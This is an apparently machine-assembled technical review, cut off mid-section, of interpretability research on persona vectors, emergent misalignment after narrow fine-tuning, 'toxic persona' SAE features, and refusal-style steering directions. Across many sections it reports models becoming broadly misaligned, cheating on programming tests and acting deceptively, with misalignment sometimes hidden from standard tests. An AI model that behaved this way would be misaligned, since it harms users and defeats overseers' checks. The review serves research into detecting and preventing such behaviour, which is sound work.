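The Assistant Axis seems to originate in the base model. When Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's answers through Gemma's base version, they found nearly the same components. This is weak evidence, since both versions processed the same texts and the components could reflect differences in the writing. Steering is a better test. Base models steered towards the assistant end of the axis more often completed "My job is to" with supportive professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose.

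*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looked for the origin of four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. A base model is not trained to follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what he would do. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. The representations could have formed even earlier, because the procedure only works once a model can write coherently.

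Vectors from these early versions could steer the finished chat model. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final pretraining vectors, which is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. But that similarity means they shared only about 9% of their squared length. Most of the vector had changed, so the paper's conclusion that the same direction persists throughout training is too strong.

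The results only partly replicated in a second model, Apertus-8B. Its earliest available version, at 1.4% of pretraining, already gave usable vectors, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model. In OLMo's later training, the stage that used example conversations reduced impoliteness, while steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective only after the stage that used preferences between responses.

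### An audit of 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extracts vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and sorts the traits by how they respond to steering. A trait is "natural" if its average score is at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rises by no more than 10 with it. It is "steerable" if its score starts below 70 and rises by at least 10. It is "intractable" if its score starts below 70 and hardly changes, or if the procedure can't produce a usable vector.

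| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus evil |
| Primary teaching (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

Most of the natural traits were ones developers would want, such as empathy and resourcefulness. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which clinician traits were desirable, and these judgements matched the natural traits in 16 of 17 cases. The traits that rose most included hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

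Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults rather than on the defaults. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, because a trait that starts at 80 can rise by only 20 points, while one that starts at 10 can rise by 90. Steering in the opposite direction would show whether the vectors for default traits can lower them, but they did not test this systematically. They also ran no random-vector controls, so some of the gains may not be specific to the trait.

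"Intractable" describes the limits of the procedure more than what the model contains. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused to write examples of evil, but the researchers obtained a working vector with another method.

They also steered Qwen with every pair of the 19 general traits. Both traits remained strong in 64 of the 171 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened substantially in 40. All 40 combined two traits that were steerable individually. Vectors that work alone can therefore interfere with each other, so anyone combining them needs to test the combination.

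A full set of steering tests took about 3 to 13 hours per trait on one graphics processor. The unsteered score, together with a check for refusals, predicted the label correctly for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss. These figures are less impressive than they sound because the unsteered score is part of the label's definition, but predicting labels this way could still save an auditor a lot of computation.

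### Instructions, judges and lists of roles

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models acting on instructions. The evil prompts in *Steering at the Source* (2026) begin by telling the model it is an evil assistant, while the neutral ones tell it that it is a helpful assistant. The two sets therefore differ in whether the model leaves its default persona, as well as in malice, so an evil vector could partly represent playing a character. Comparing an evil pirate with a kind pirate would remove much of the difference in persona.

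A model's self-description can also differ from its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), persona prompts reliably changed models' answers to personality questionnaires, but did not consistently change their sycophancy or risk-taking in behavioural tests. A vector extracted from answers to questions about values and attitudes could have the same weakness.

The judge may add to the problem by favoring exaggerated answers. The procedure keeps only answers that clearly show the trait, so obvious flattery is more likely to pass than quiet avoidance of contradicting the user. Refusals distort the sample further, and *Neural Transparency* warns that traits with many refused answers may have less faithful vectors. Zeng and colleagues found that two judges gave similar patterns of scores for three traits, but both judges are language models and could easily share a preference for exaggerated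 examples. For one of the models in their study, the judge was also scoring its own writing.

Length is another likely confound. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), 33 to 50% of the pairs of behaviours tested affected each other significantly. A single pattern, largely a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in these side effects. A vector that seems to make a model more "conscientious" might partly just make its answers longer, so researchers should compare answers of similar length.

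The list of roles matters most for the Assistant Axis, because principal component analysis finds whatever varies most across that list. A list with many ghosts and bards as well as office workers will tend to produce an axis that separates the ghosts and bards from the office workers, while a list of only occupations might produce one between manual and clerical work. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete.

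The method used to build the vectors may also have favoured an assistant axis. With 275 roles and at least 377 vectors, at least 102 roles must have contributed two vectors, one for full role-play and one for partial role-play, in which the model still called itself an AI. The difference between full and partial role-play is close to what the axis is supposed to measure. The agreement between the three models is also less surprising because they all used the same roles and questions. The steering results don't depend on that agreement and are the stronger evidence that the axis affects how readily a model takes on a character.

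### Is a persona one internal object?

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that some personas are real internal structures. They say that a persona vector gives access to a broad set of behaviours already present in the weights, and that this is why a single direction can change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. They also propose that these vectors form a space with a few stable regions, each corresponding to a coherent character, and that models tend to settle in these regions.

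To test how a persona persists, they used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B comes to describe itself as conscious. They edited the information that attention had stored from the model's earlier replies, moving it towards the assistant end of the axis without changing the text. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the edited model called itself a language model all ten times. Earlier activations therefore helped to maintain the persona.

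But the persona did not seem to be active throughout the conversation. While the model processed the user's messages, its position on the axis was almost the same whether or not capping had kept its replies near the assistant end. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis at those moments to represent the user.

The evidence for stable regions is weaker. If a model tended to stay in a region, its earlier position should help predict its next one, but Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message. Sending the same message after different conversation histories would test this directly.

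Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, give evidence that personas are not self-contained. They used SAEs to compare Gemma-3-4B-IT acting as its default assistant, playing four assigned characters (a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog), and writing a story. Across three layers, the assistant shared 98 of the selected features with the assigned characters but only 12 with the stories. The assigned characters seemed to keep a core of assistant features and add others for tone and subject matter, such as teaching or animals.

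The experiment's design explains part of this difference. The assistant and the assigned characters responded to largely the same user messages, while the story prompts were different requests, so some features shared by the assistant and the characters may respond to the messages. Danilov and colleagues also discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, which would hide anything common to all three. Even so, an assigned character looks more like a modified assistant than a replacement. Anthropic found a similar mixture of character and assistant when it told Claude 3.5 Haiku to be a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Features for a child speaking strengthened an existing "I don't know" response, although the model could answer the question by default.

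Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, argue that a persona needs several directions. They trained a classifier to detect whether a prompt contained a persona instruction, projected out the direction it used, and repeated this, stopping just before detection fell to chance. Scaling down all these directions significantly weakened five of six personas in Llama. However, the classifier used activations from the prompt, so it may have detected the instruction's wording rather than the persona. Two of the six "personas" were also styles, the use of emoji and the use of capital letters. For refusal, a single difference-in-means direction had a larger effect than the whole set.

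*PersonaManifold* (2026) questions whether straight directions can adequately represent personas. It describes persona representations as curved, so a straight path between two unusual characters can pass through activations that correspond to neither.

The evidence best supports treating a persona as a combination of shared parts that a single direction can often shift together. Such a direction is useful for monitoring and control, but removing it may not remove the persona. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found that when an instruction changes a model's sycophancy, most of that change can occur outside the direction used to steer sycophancy.

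## Finding the persona features that fine-tuning strengthens

Fine-tuning can change a model's character even when the model is not instructed to change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This spread from narrow training to broadly harmful behavior is called emergent misalignment.

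In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. They still wrote insecure code at a similar rate, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), so learning to write such code is not enough to cause broad misalignment.

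Later results cast some doubt on the control. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, put the test questions inside text that resembled the teaching requests. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never on the plain questions. GPT-4o models barely changed (0.3%). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that, in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teaching version did not produce less misalignment than plain insecure code. Its misalignment rates were 4.5 to 8.0%, against 1.8 to 5.2% for the plain code.

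### The comparison, step by step

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change behind this behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They also trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. Their procedure was:

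1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 prompts, and record each feature's average activation in both.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations and have a judge model score the answers. For the 40 features with the strongest effect, find the greatest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment at that strength.
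4. Subtract the same directions in the fine-tuned models, to see whether the misalignment falls.
5. Label the ten features from the texts that activate them most.

To test whether a misaligned model relies on a feature, it is better to subtract the feature from that model than to add it to an aligned one.

Any fine-tuning changes many features, so comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original can mislead. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, were surprised that the features they had linked to misalignment in Llama also grew after training on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. If a feature averages 1 in the original model, 3 after good advice and 4 after bad advice, then training on bad advice raised it by 3, but only 1 of that is specific to the bad advice. To correct for this, researchers can fine-tune a second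 model on good answers from the same field and subtract its activations instead of the original model's.

The comparison also can't find concepts that are new to the fine-tuned model, because the SAE only has features it learned before fine-tuning. A crosscoder could learn features for them, but sparsity artefacts can make features shared by both models look new.

### The toxic-persona feature

The feature with the tenth-largest rise had the strongest effect on misalignment, and Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting it removed nearly all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code but left some in the model trained on bad legal information. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire.

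Different features caused different misbehaviour. The toxic-persona feature made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while a feature for satire did produce errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and they gave more absurd answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed, so a feature that explains the overall rate may explain some behaviours badly.

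To test why training would strengthen this feature, Wang and colleagues added it to the original model and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Predictions improved on every bad-advice data set and got worse on almost all the good ones. Training rewards better prediction, so strengthening the feature is one quick way to fit the bad advice, and this also changes the model's other answers.

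### As a warning sign

The feature became more active before the standard test detected misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad fine-tuning examples, its activation rose with as little as 5% bad data. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

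Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that some of these models may already have been misaligned when the test read zero. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code looked normal on the plain questions, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to format its reply as a Python string. They saw some of this effect even with 5% insecure code.

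Something similar may happen after repair. Wang and colleagues reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the toxic-persona feature did not return to its original level. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution about fast repairs, because quick realignment in its experiments was largely an artefact of differences in response length.

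The feature may not reliably detect misalignment in other models. It separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, but Wang and colleagues had picked it by studying those same misaligned models. It was also not very active in models trained on human-written data, some of which gave many misaligned answers. Those models were often incoherent, and the researchers think a different process was at work, but an auditor who monitored only this feature would have missed them.

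An auditor may also not know which behaviour to test for. To imitate that situation, the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic-persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, but two of the ten fell outside the top 1,000. Someone reading the first hundred labels would have found these four features, but would have had no steering results to show that they mattered.

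### Assistant features that weaken

Features at the other end of the ranking became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes steering with the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The one with the largest drop is active on explanatory and instructional web pages, and in conversations it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it to the misaligned models reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1%.

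Subtracting such features from the original model often did little, whereas the toxic-persona feature worked in both directions. OpenAI concludes that misaligned-persona features drive the behaviour and assistant features protect against it. The claim about assistant features is less certain. If a protective feature were the only thing preventing the behaviour, removing it should have produced it. A strong push towards clear, practical advice might override whatever else the model was about to write, as a firm system prompt might. Restoring the feature only to its original level would be a fairer test.

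### Latent attribution

Features that change most during fine-tuning need not cause the behaviour. A model trained on bad medical advice may have more active features for medicine, for short answers or for a confident tone, none of which makes it recommend crimes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked features by their estimated effect on a chosen completion. ("Latent" is another word for an SAE feature.)

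Ideally, one would replace an activation's extent along each feature's direction with its usual value, and measure how much less likely the completion became. With two million features, that would take two million runs of the model. Attribution estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation. Let *a* be the activation at one token of the prompt, *ā* the average activation over many prompts and *d* the feature's direction. *L* is the loss on the completion, which is lower when the completion is more likely, and *g* is the gradient of *L* with respect to *a*. The estimated rise in loss is:

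δ = −(*g*·*d*) × ((*a* − *ā*)·*d*)

The first factor measures how sensitive the completion is to the feature, and the second measures how far the feature is from its usual level. If the extent along *d* is 4, its average is 1 and the gradient along *d* is −0.5, then δ is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so removing the feature would make the completion less likely. If a medical-vocabulary feature rose from 1 to 9 during fine-tuning but the gradient along it is zero, δ is zero. A feature that would strongly promote the completion also has a δ of zero if it is at its usual level. Attribution therefore comes closer than steering to testing which features the model used.

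The researchers average δ over the tokens of the prompt, then repeat this with a second completion of the same prompt, one that lacks the behaviour. They take the difference and average it over many pairs. The subtraction removes what the two completions have in common. The method needs only one model, but it assumes that the loss changes linearly between the actual and the usual value. Because it uses only the prompt's tokens, it would miss a feature that becomes important halfway through the answer.

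Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried it on two models. The first gave inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions from it. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs from it. For each model, they steered with the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by change in activation. More of the features chosen by attribution could shift the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

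The same feature had the largest effect of any tested in both studies. Adding it to aligned models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers call it "provocative" because the web text that activates it most is long, emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it produces incendiary prose. Flattering a user and recommending violence don't seem to come from the same persona, but both involve exaggeration, so this feature may have more to do with style than with persona.

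### Tests in open-weight models

Arditi and Chen had done similar work in May 2025 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured the change in average activation at the last token before the answer, and ranked features by how closely their directions matched it. Ablating ten selected features at one layer reduced misalignment considerably in both models but did not eliminate it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the comparison to four models, using good-advice models as the baseline. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they read the features' labels before steering. From the 200 features that had risen most in each field, they chose 25 to 39 per model whose labels suggested jailbreaks (prompts that try to get past a model's restrictions), manipulation, mockery and the like, and steered with those.

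| Model | Features steered | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last column uses the paper's detailed results. The paper's summary gives lower fine-tuning figures for Llama and Qwen, and by those figures, steering with Llama's best feature appears to outdo fine-tuning. In the detailed results, steering outdid fine-tuning only in the two Gemma models.

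The 62.1% comes from the most effective of 29 features at its most effective strength, on 240 answers to eight questions. The typical selected feature had a much smaller effect. In Gemma 2, the selected features averaged 4.63%, compared with 0.06% for features drawn at random from the same 200. The random features are a demanding control because fine-tuning had strengthened them too. The labels clearly helped to pick out the features that matter. Vetter and colleagues give these averages for three models but not for Gemma 3, where they found the 62.1%.

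How much fine-tuning strengthened a feature did not predict how well the feature steered the model, which supports the case for attribution. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently suppress it in models trained on different fields, possibly because those models had become misaligned through other features. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened often suppressed misalignment well. For example, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut the misalignment rate in Llama's medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%.

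#### Web documents behind the features

Vetter and colleagues then asked what kind of pretraining text the features come from. Developers have not published these models' training data, so the researchers ranked a million web documents from an open collection by each causal feature's average activation. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and ironic or mocking opinion pieces on many subjects.

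Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after a model had cleaned them up and paired each with a suitable request. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead used each document as inspiration for a new request and answer, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with incoherence below 10%. Pairs inspired by random documents gave 4.0% under the same settings. The subject matter therefore contributes a good deal, but the text must also be written as an assistant's answer, in a model's wording, or both. The experiment can't separate the effects of format and wording, and it doesn't show that such documents created the features.

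### A darker character or damaged characters?

Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give it. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. Both effects could happen together.

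In one study, models played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times as each character. Training GPT-4o on insecure code raised the share of answers at either end of the scale from 19% to 73%. Answers also became less repeatable. Across four model families, robustness, the inverse of the typical variation between repeated answers, fell by 75%.

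Much of this also happened after training on secure code, which raised GPT-4o's extreme answers to 48% and lowered robustness by 60% across the four families. Only the remainder is specific to harmful data. The word "collapse" also does not fit entirely, because although the characters became cruder, the differences between their average answers grew by 70%.

Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3-235B's activations on 1,000 character descriptions. They measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry the variation among the characters. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along perpendicular directions, the ratio is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …). It is 4 for four equal variances and 1 when only one variance is non-zero. Shifting every character's activations by the same amount towards evil would not change it. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code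 model than in the original, a change about seven percentage points larger than the secure-code model's. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two models' changes was only half a percentage point. Each condition had only one training run.

Strengthening a dark character could explain some of these results without collapse. Suppose the tour guide normally answers 3, but the dark character takes over on some attempts and answers 0. The guide's answers would become more extreme and less repeatable, even though the model could still represent the guide perfectly well. However, original models playing a toxic character give low ratings to care and fairness, while the insecure-code models, with no role assigned, still rate both highly. This difference counts against the simplest version of the explanation.

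Two experiments would help distinguish between the accounts. The first would subtract the toxic-persona feature while the misaligned model plays its roles. If a dark character has been interfering with the roles, the guide's answers should recover, but if the model's representation of the guide is damaged, they should stay crude and unstable even as the misalignment falls. Costa and Vicente suggest the second, which would train the model on harmful data while penalising any change in the characters' questionnaire answers. If the assistant still became misaligned, that would show that collapse is not necessary for misalignment.

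Neither account is much help in predicting which prompts will bring out the misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could partly predict this before any fine-tuning. The closer a prompt's activation was to the average activation of the training prompts, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. That figure is for groups of up to 20 prompts at each model's best layer, so single prompts are harder to predict.

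Li and colleagues regard this as evidence against an evil persona, because models that were merely told to be evil showed no such pattern on average. But although the average correlation was −0.08, correlations in individual models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. The evidence would also fit a persona that appears mainly in contexts resembling its training data, and Dubiński and colleagues' results with teaching prompts and Python strings suggest such a persona.

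### What does "toxic persona" claim?

Wang and colleagues use "persona feature" to mean a feature that represents a simulated character with consistent traits, rather than one trait. The text that activates the feature most includes a wartime fighter pilot joking with a corporal about shooting at a crowd, a fan-fiction character plotting a forced marriage, a news report on an award for sexist remarks, and a sardonic history of Texas. The description "offensive or callous speech, often in quotation" would fit these passages about as well, and it doesn't require a character who persists from one sentence to the next.

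The best evidence for the label "persona" comes from jailbreaks. The feature's highest activation on a prompt distinguished jailbreaks that assign a transgressive character from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. This means that a random jailbreak of the first kind has a 93% chance of scoring above a random one of the second, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the judge that sorted the prompts looked for a character described in detail. Such prompts are probably longer and contain more offensive material, and a longer text has more chances to produce a high activation. Matching the prompts for length and offensiveness would show whether these differences explain the result.

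In its public summary, OpenAI calls the same feature "misaligned persona". That name describes the effect of steering with the feature, so it can't explain why steering causes misalignment. The text that activates a feature isn't enough to establish what the feature does either, as Anthropic's two "green" features showed.

A direct test would give the same words to different speakers. The fighter pilot says, "We really sprayed them!" A gardener could say the same about her roses. If the feature responds to the character, it should be active for the pilot but not for the gardener, and it should stay active when the pilot then politely asks for more tea. If it becomes inactive when he asks for tea, it represents callous talk rather than a persona.

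## Separating style from refusal and persona

Style is a confound in studies of refusal and persona because people recognise both mostly by their wording. Developers also want to control style for its own sake. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares steering vectors for many stylistic traits in two models. In both, formal tone, informal tone and bullet points were among the ten traits that steering controlled best, while rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the ten it controlled worst. Steering worked best on traits that models commonly use and that shape a whole response. Formality is one of these, so a refusal direction that contains some formality could visibly change a model's writing without changing its decisions much.

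### How wording enters a direction

*TopoSteer* (2026) models the difference between the two sides of a contrastive pair as a sum:

difference = context + wording + behaviour

This is an assumption, but it helps in comparing designs. In the pairs that *TopoSteer* considers, both sides have the same prompt and differ only in the answer, so the context term is zero but the wording term is not. If the answers are "Yes" and "No", for example, the activations differ by some vector *t* whatever the question was. When "Yes" shows the trait in a fraction *p* of the pairs, the average difference contains (2*p* − 1)*t*. An even split therefore removes *t*, while a 75% share leaves half of it.

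Balancing works here because either word can express the trait. "I can't help with that" is a refusal in almost any context, so researchers can't balance it the same way. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead uses an SAE to separate the concepts mixed in a difference in means. This works only if the SAE has separate features for the phrase and the decision to refuse, and feature absorption could merge them.

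The opposite design keeps the response identical and changes the prompt before it. Wording then cancels out, but context does not.

### Changing the vocabulary of a refusal

The earlier example of Gemma-2-9B-IT changing the vocabulary of its refusals comes from *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, in which Khindkar and Povarova tried to keep the decision to refuse fixed. They asked the model for its system prompt and other internal instructions. At layer 20, they added a direction computed as the difference between the model's mean activations on ten harmful requests and on ten ordinary questions. A strength of 1 adds the average gap between the two groups along this direction.

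They also tried the reverse, steering the model's responses to harmful requests with a direction built from questions about the model itself. They measured the results with two lists, one of safety words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" and one of phrases such as "language model" and "as an AI". The table shows matches per 100 tokens.

| Strength | Safety vocabulary, questions about the model | Self-description, harmful requests |
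|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 | 1.91 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 | 2.75 |
| Random direction | 1.13 to 2.16 | 0.22 |

Each steered figure is an average over only ten prompts, but the rise in safety vocabulary does not come from just one or two of them. Without steering, half the responses contained no safety vocabulary, and a single response contained more than half of the matches. At a steering strength of 2, nine of the ten responses had safety-vocabulary rates between 9.6 and 13.2.

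The experiment held the decision fixed only in a broad sense, because the refusal classifier also counts evasive answers as refusals. In two of the three published examples, steering replaced an evasive answer with an explicit refusal. For example, when asked for its safety guidelines, the unsteered model introduced itself as Gemma, while the steered model replied that it could not fulfil the request. The safety list includes "I cannot provide", so a switch from evasion to explicit refusal can raise the safety count by itself. In the third example, the model refused with and without steering, but its stated reason changed from confidentiality to harm, which is a change in content as well as style.

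Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the harmful-content direction carries refusal vocabulary, while the other direction mainly identifies the type of request. The increases they report are 7.82 and 2.54, about a threefold difference rather than the roughly tenfold one they claim, and the second increase is larger relative to its starting point. The counts also come from different word lists and different requests, so they aren't on a common scale. The asymmetry also appeared in the smaller Gemma-2-2B-IT, where the harmful-content direction raised safety vocabulary from 1.72 to 6.37 and the other direction had no clear effect.

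A further experiment shows how a refusal detector can measure style instead of refusal. When the researchers ablated 250 SAE features linked to questions about the model, the refusal rate on those questions fell from 100% to 35% according to the phrase-based classifier. But a judge model classified 90% of the responses as still refusing or evading the question, so most of the apparent drop came from responses that no longer used the usual refusal phrases.

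Features linked to harmful content can also affect whether the model refuses. Holding 250 of them at their usual level for harmful requests made the model refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions, while random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts. One refused question was about learning Spanish, which the model called "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". These features therefore affect the vocabulary of refusals and sometimes cause the model to refuse when it otherwise wouldn't.

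### The reason given for refusing

Joad and colleagues likewise found that different refusal directions produce different stated reasons, but their categories also differed in subject matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts matched in subject and sentence structure, such as four requests for a phone number. Each set has one prompt about something fictional or unknowable, one request for something sensitive, and two close variants of these that the model can answer. All six models in the study refused the first two prompts and answered the variants.

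The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Each refusal has its own matched control, so this similarity does not come from subtracting the same benign average from both, as it could for most of Joad and colleagues' directions. The parts specific to each kind diverged mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the reason later.

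Style could account for some of what the two directions share. In the final layer of the Llama model that the researchers had trained further to refuse, the shared direction promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". If most refusals of both kinds begin with an apology, the shared direction could represent the apology rather than the decision to refuse. However, the two directions were most similar in the first half of the network, which suggests that they share more than the choice of an opening word. Steering with either direction also generally increased refusals, although the effect varied widely between models. The evidence that the type-specific directions change the stated reason for refusing is weaker, because Son and colleagues illustrate it with responses to one matched pair of prompts.

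### The same text with two described speakers

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf used identical responses to keep the vocabulary of malicious answers out of the persona directions. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning on harmful data:

1. Have the model answer a question under a neutral system prompt, and save the answer.
2. Run the model on the saved answer twice. One system prompt describes a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other describes a cautious and helpful writer.
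3. At each of 24 middle layers, average the residual stream over the answer's tokens, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Repeat for 12 questions in one field, and find the four perpendicular directions that best capture the 288 differences. All combinations of these directions form a four-dimensional subspace.
5. Do the same for medicine, finance, sports and code, and combine the four subspaces into a shared core of eight directions.

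Nadaf built style and topic cores the same way, with 12 pairs of descriptions each. The style pairs included formal and casual writers, and terse and florid ones.

To compare two subspaces, he averaged the squared cosines of the angles between them. The average is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Comparison | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspaces from different fields | 0.513 | 0.0008 |
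| Style subspaces from different fields | 0.801 | 0.0008 |
| Persona core and style core | 0.182 | 0.0016 |
| Persona core and topic core | 0.097 | 0.0016 |

The four fields share much of their persona subspace. About 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The other 18% overlaps with it, more than a hundred times the overlap expected by chance, so persona and style are distinct here but not independent.

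The 82% applies to this style core, which comes from descriptions of writers and doesn't contain everything that might count as style. For example, a cautious adviser uses warnings and hedges, and a style core built from such contrasts might overlap more with persona. Nadaf acknowledges that different descriptions could give a different result.

The average also doesn't show how the overlap is spread across the directions. An average of 0.182 over eight directions means that the squared cosines add up to about 1.5, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two are appreciable. The two cores may therefore nearly share one direction and differ in most of the others.

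Identical text can still fit one persona description better than another. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigned to the tokens of a role-played response after the original role prompt and after a generic assistant prompt. The opening tokens were much less probable after the generic prompt, and the gap narrowed over the next several dozen tokens. The answers in Nadaf's procedure came from an aligned model, so they probably fit the cautious description better than the reckless one. The persona subspace could partly represent this mismatch, which would occur in all four fields. Repeating the procedure with recklessly written answers would reverse the mismatch without changing the descriptions.

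#### Removing and adding the subspace

Interventions gave stronger evidence that the subspace affects behaviour. After Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, 27.7% of its answers to a wide range of questions were misaligned. He then repeated the training while projecting up to four persona directions out of the activations at each of three layers. None of the answers were misaligned, even with the projection switched off for testing. Removing random subspaces of the same size instead gave a rate of 27.5%.

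The random control is weaker than it looks because four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional residual stream account for less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length on average, while the persona directions account for considerably more. Nadaf did not test a random subspace that the model uses as much as it uses the persona directions.

Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. The subspace therefore seems more important for learning the behaviour than for expressing it afterwards.

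Nadaf tested the opposite effect by steering the original model, which had received no harmful training. As the added vector grew from 10% to 30% of the typical activation length, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. Random vectors of the same length produced no misalignment. At 50%, fewer than one answer in 20 was coherent.

The steering used only the leading persona direction at each layer, but Nadaf calculated the overlap with style from the larger pooled cores. The finding that 82% of the persona core lies outside style therefore does not apply directly to the direction that caused the misalignment, which could be more or less stylistic than the core as a whole.

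#### Limits of the result

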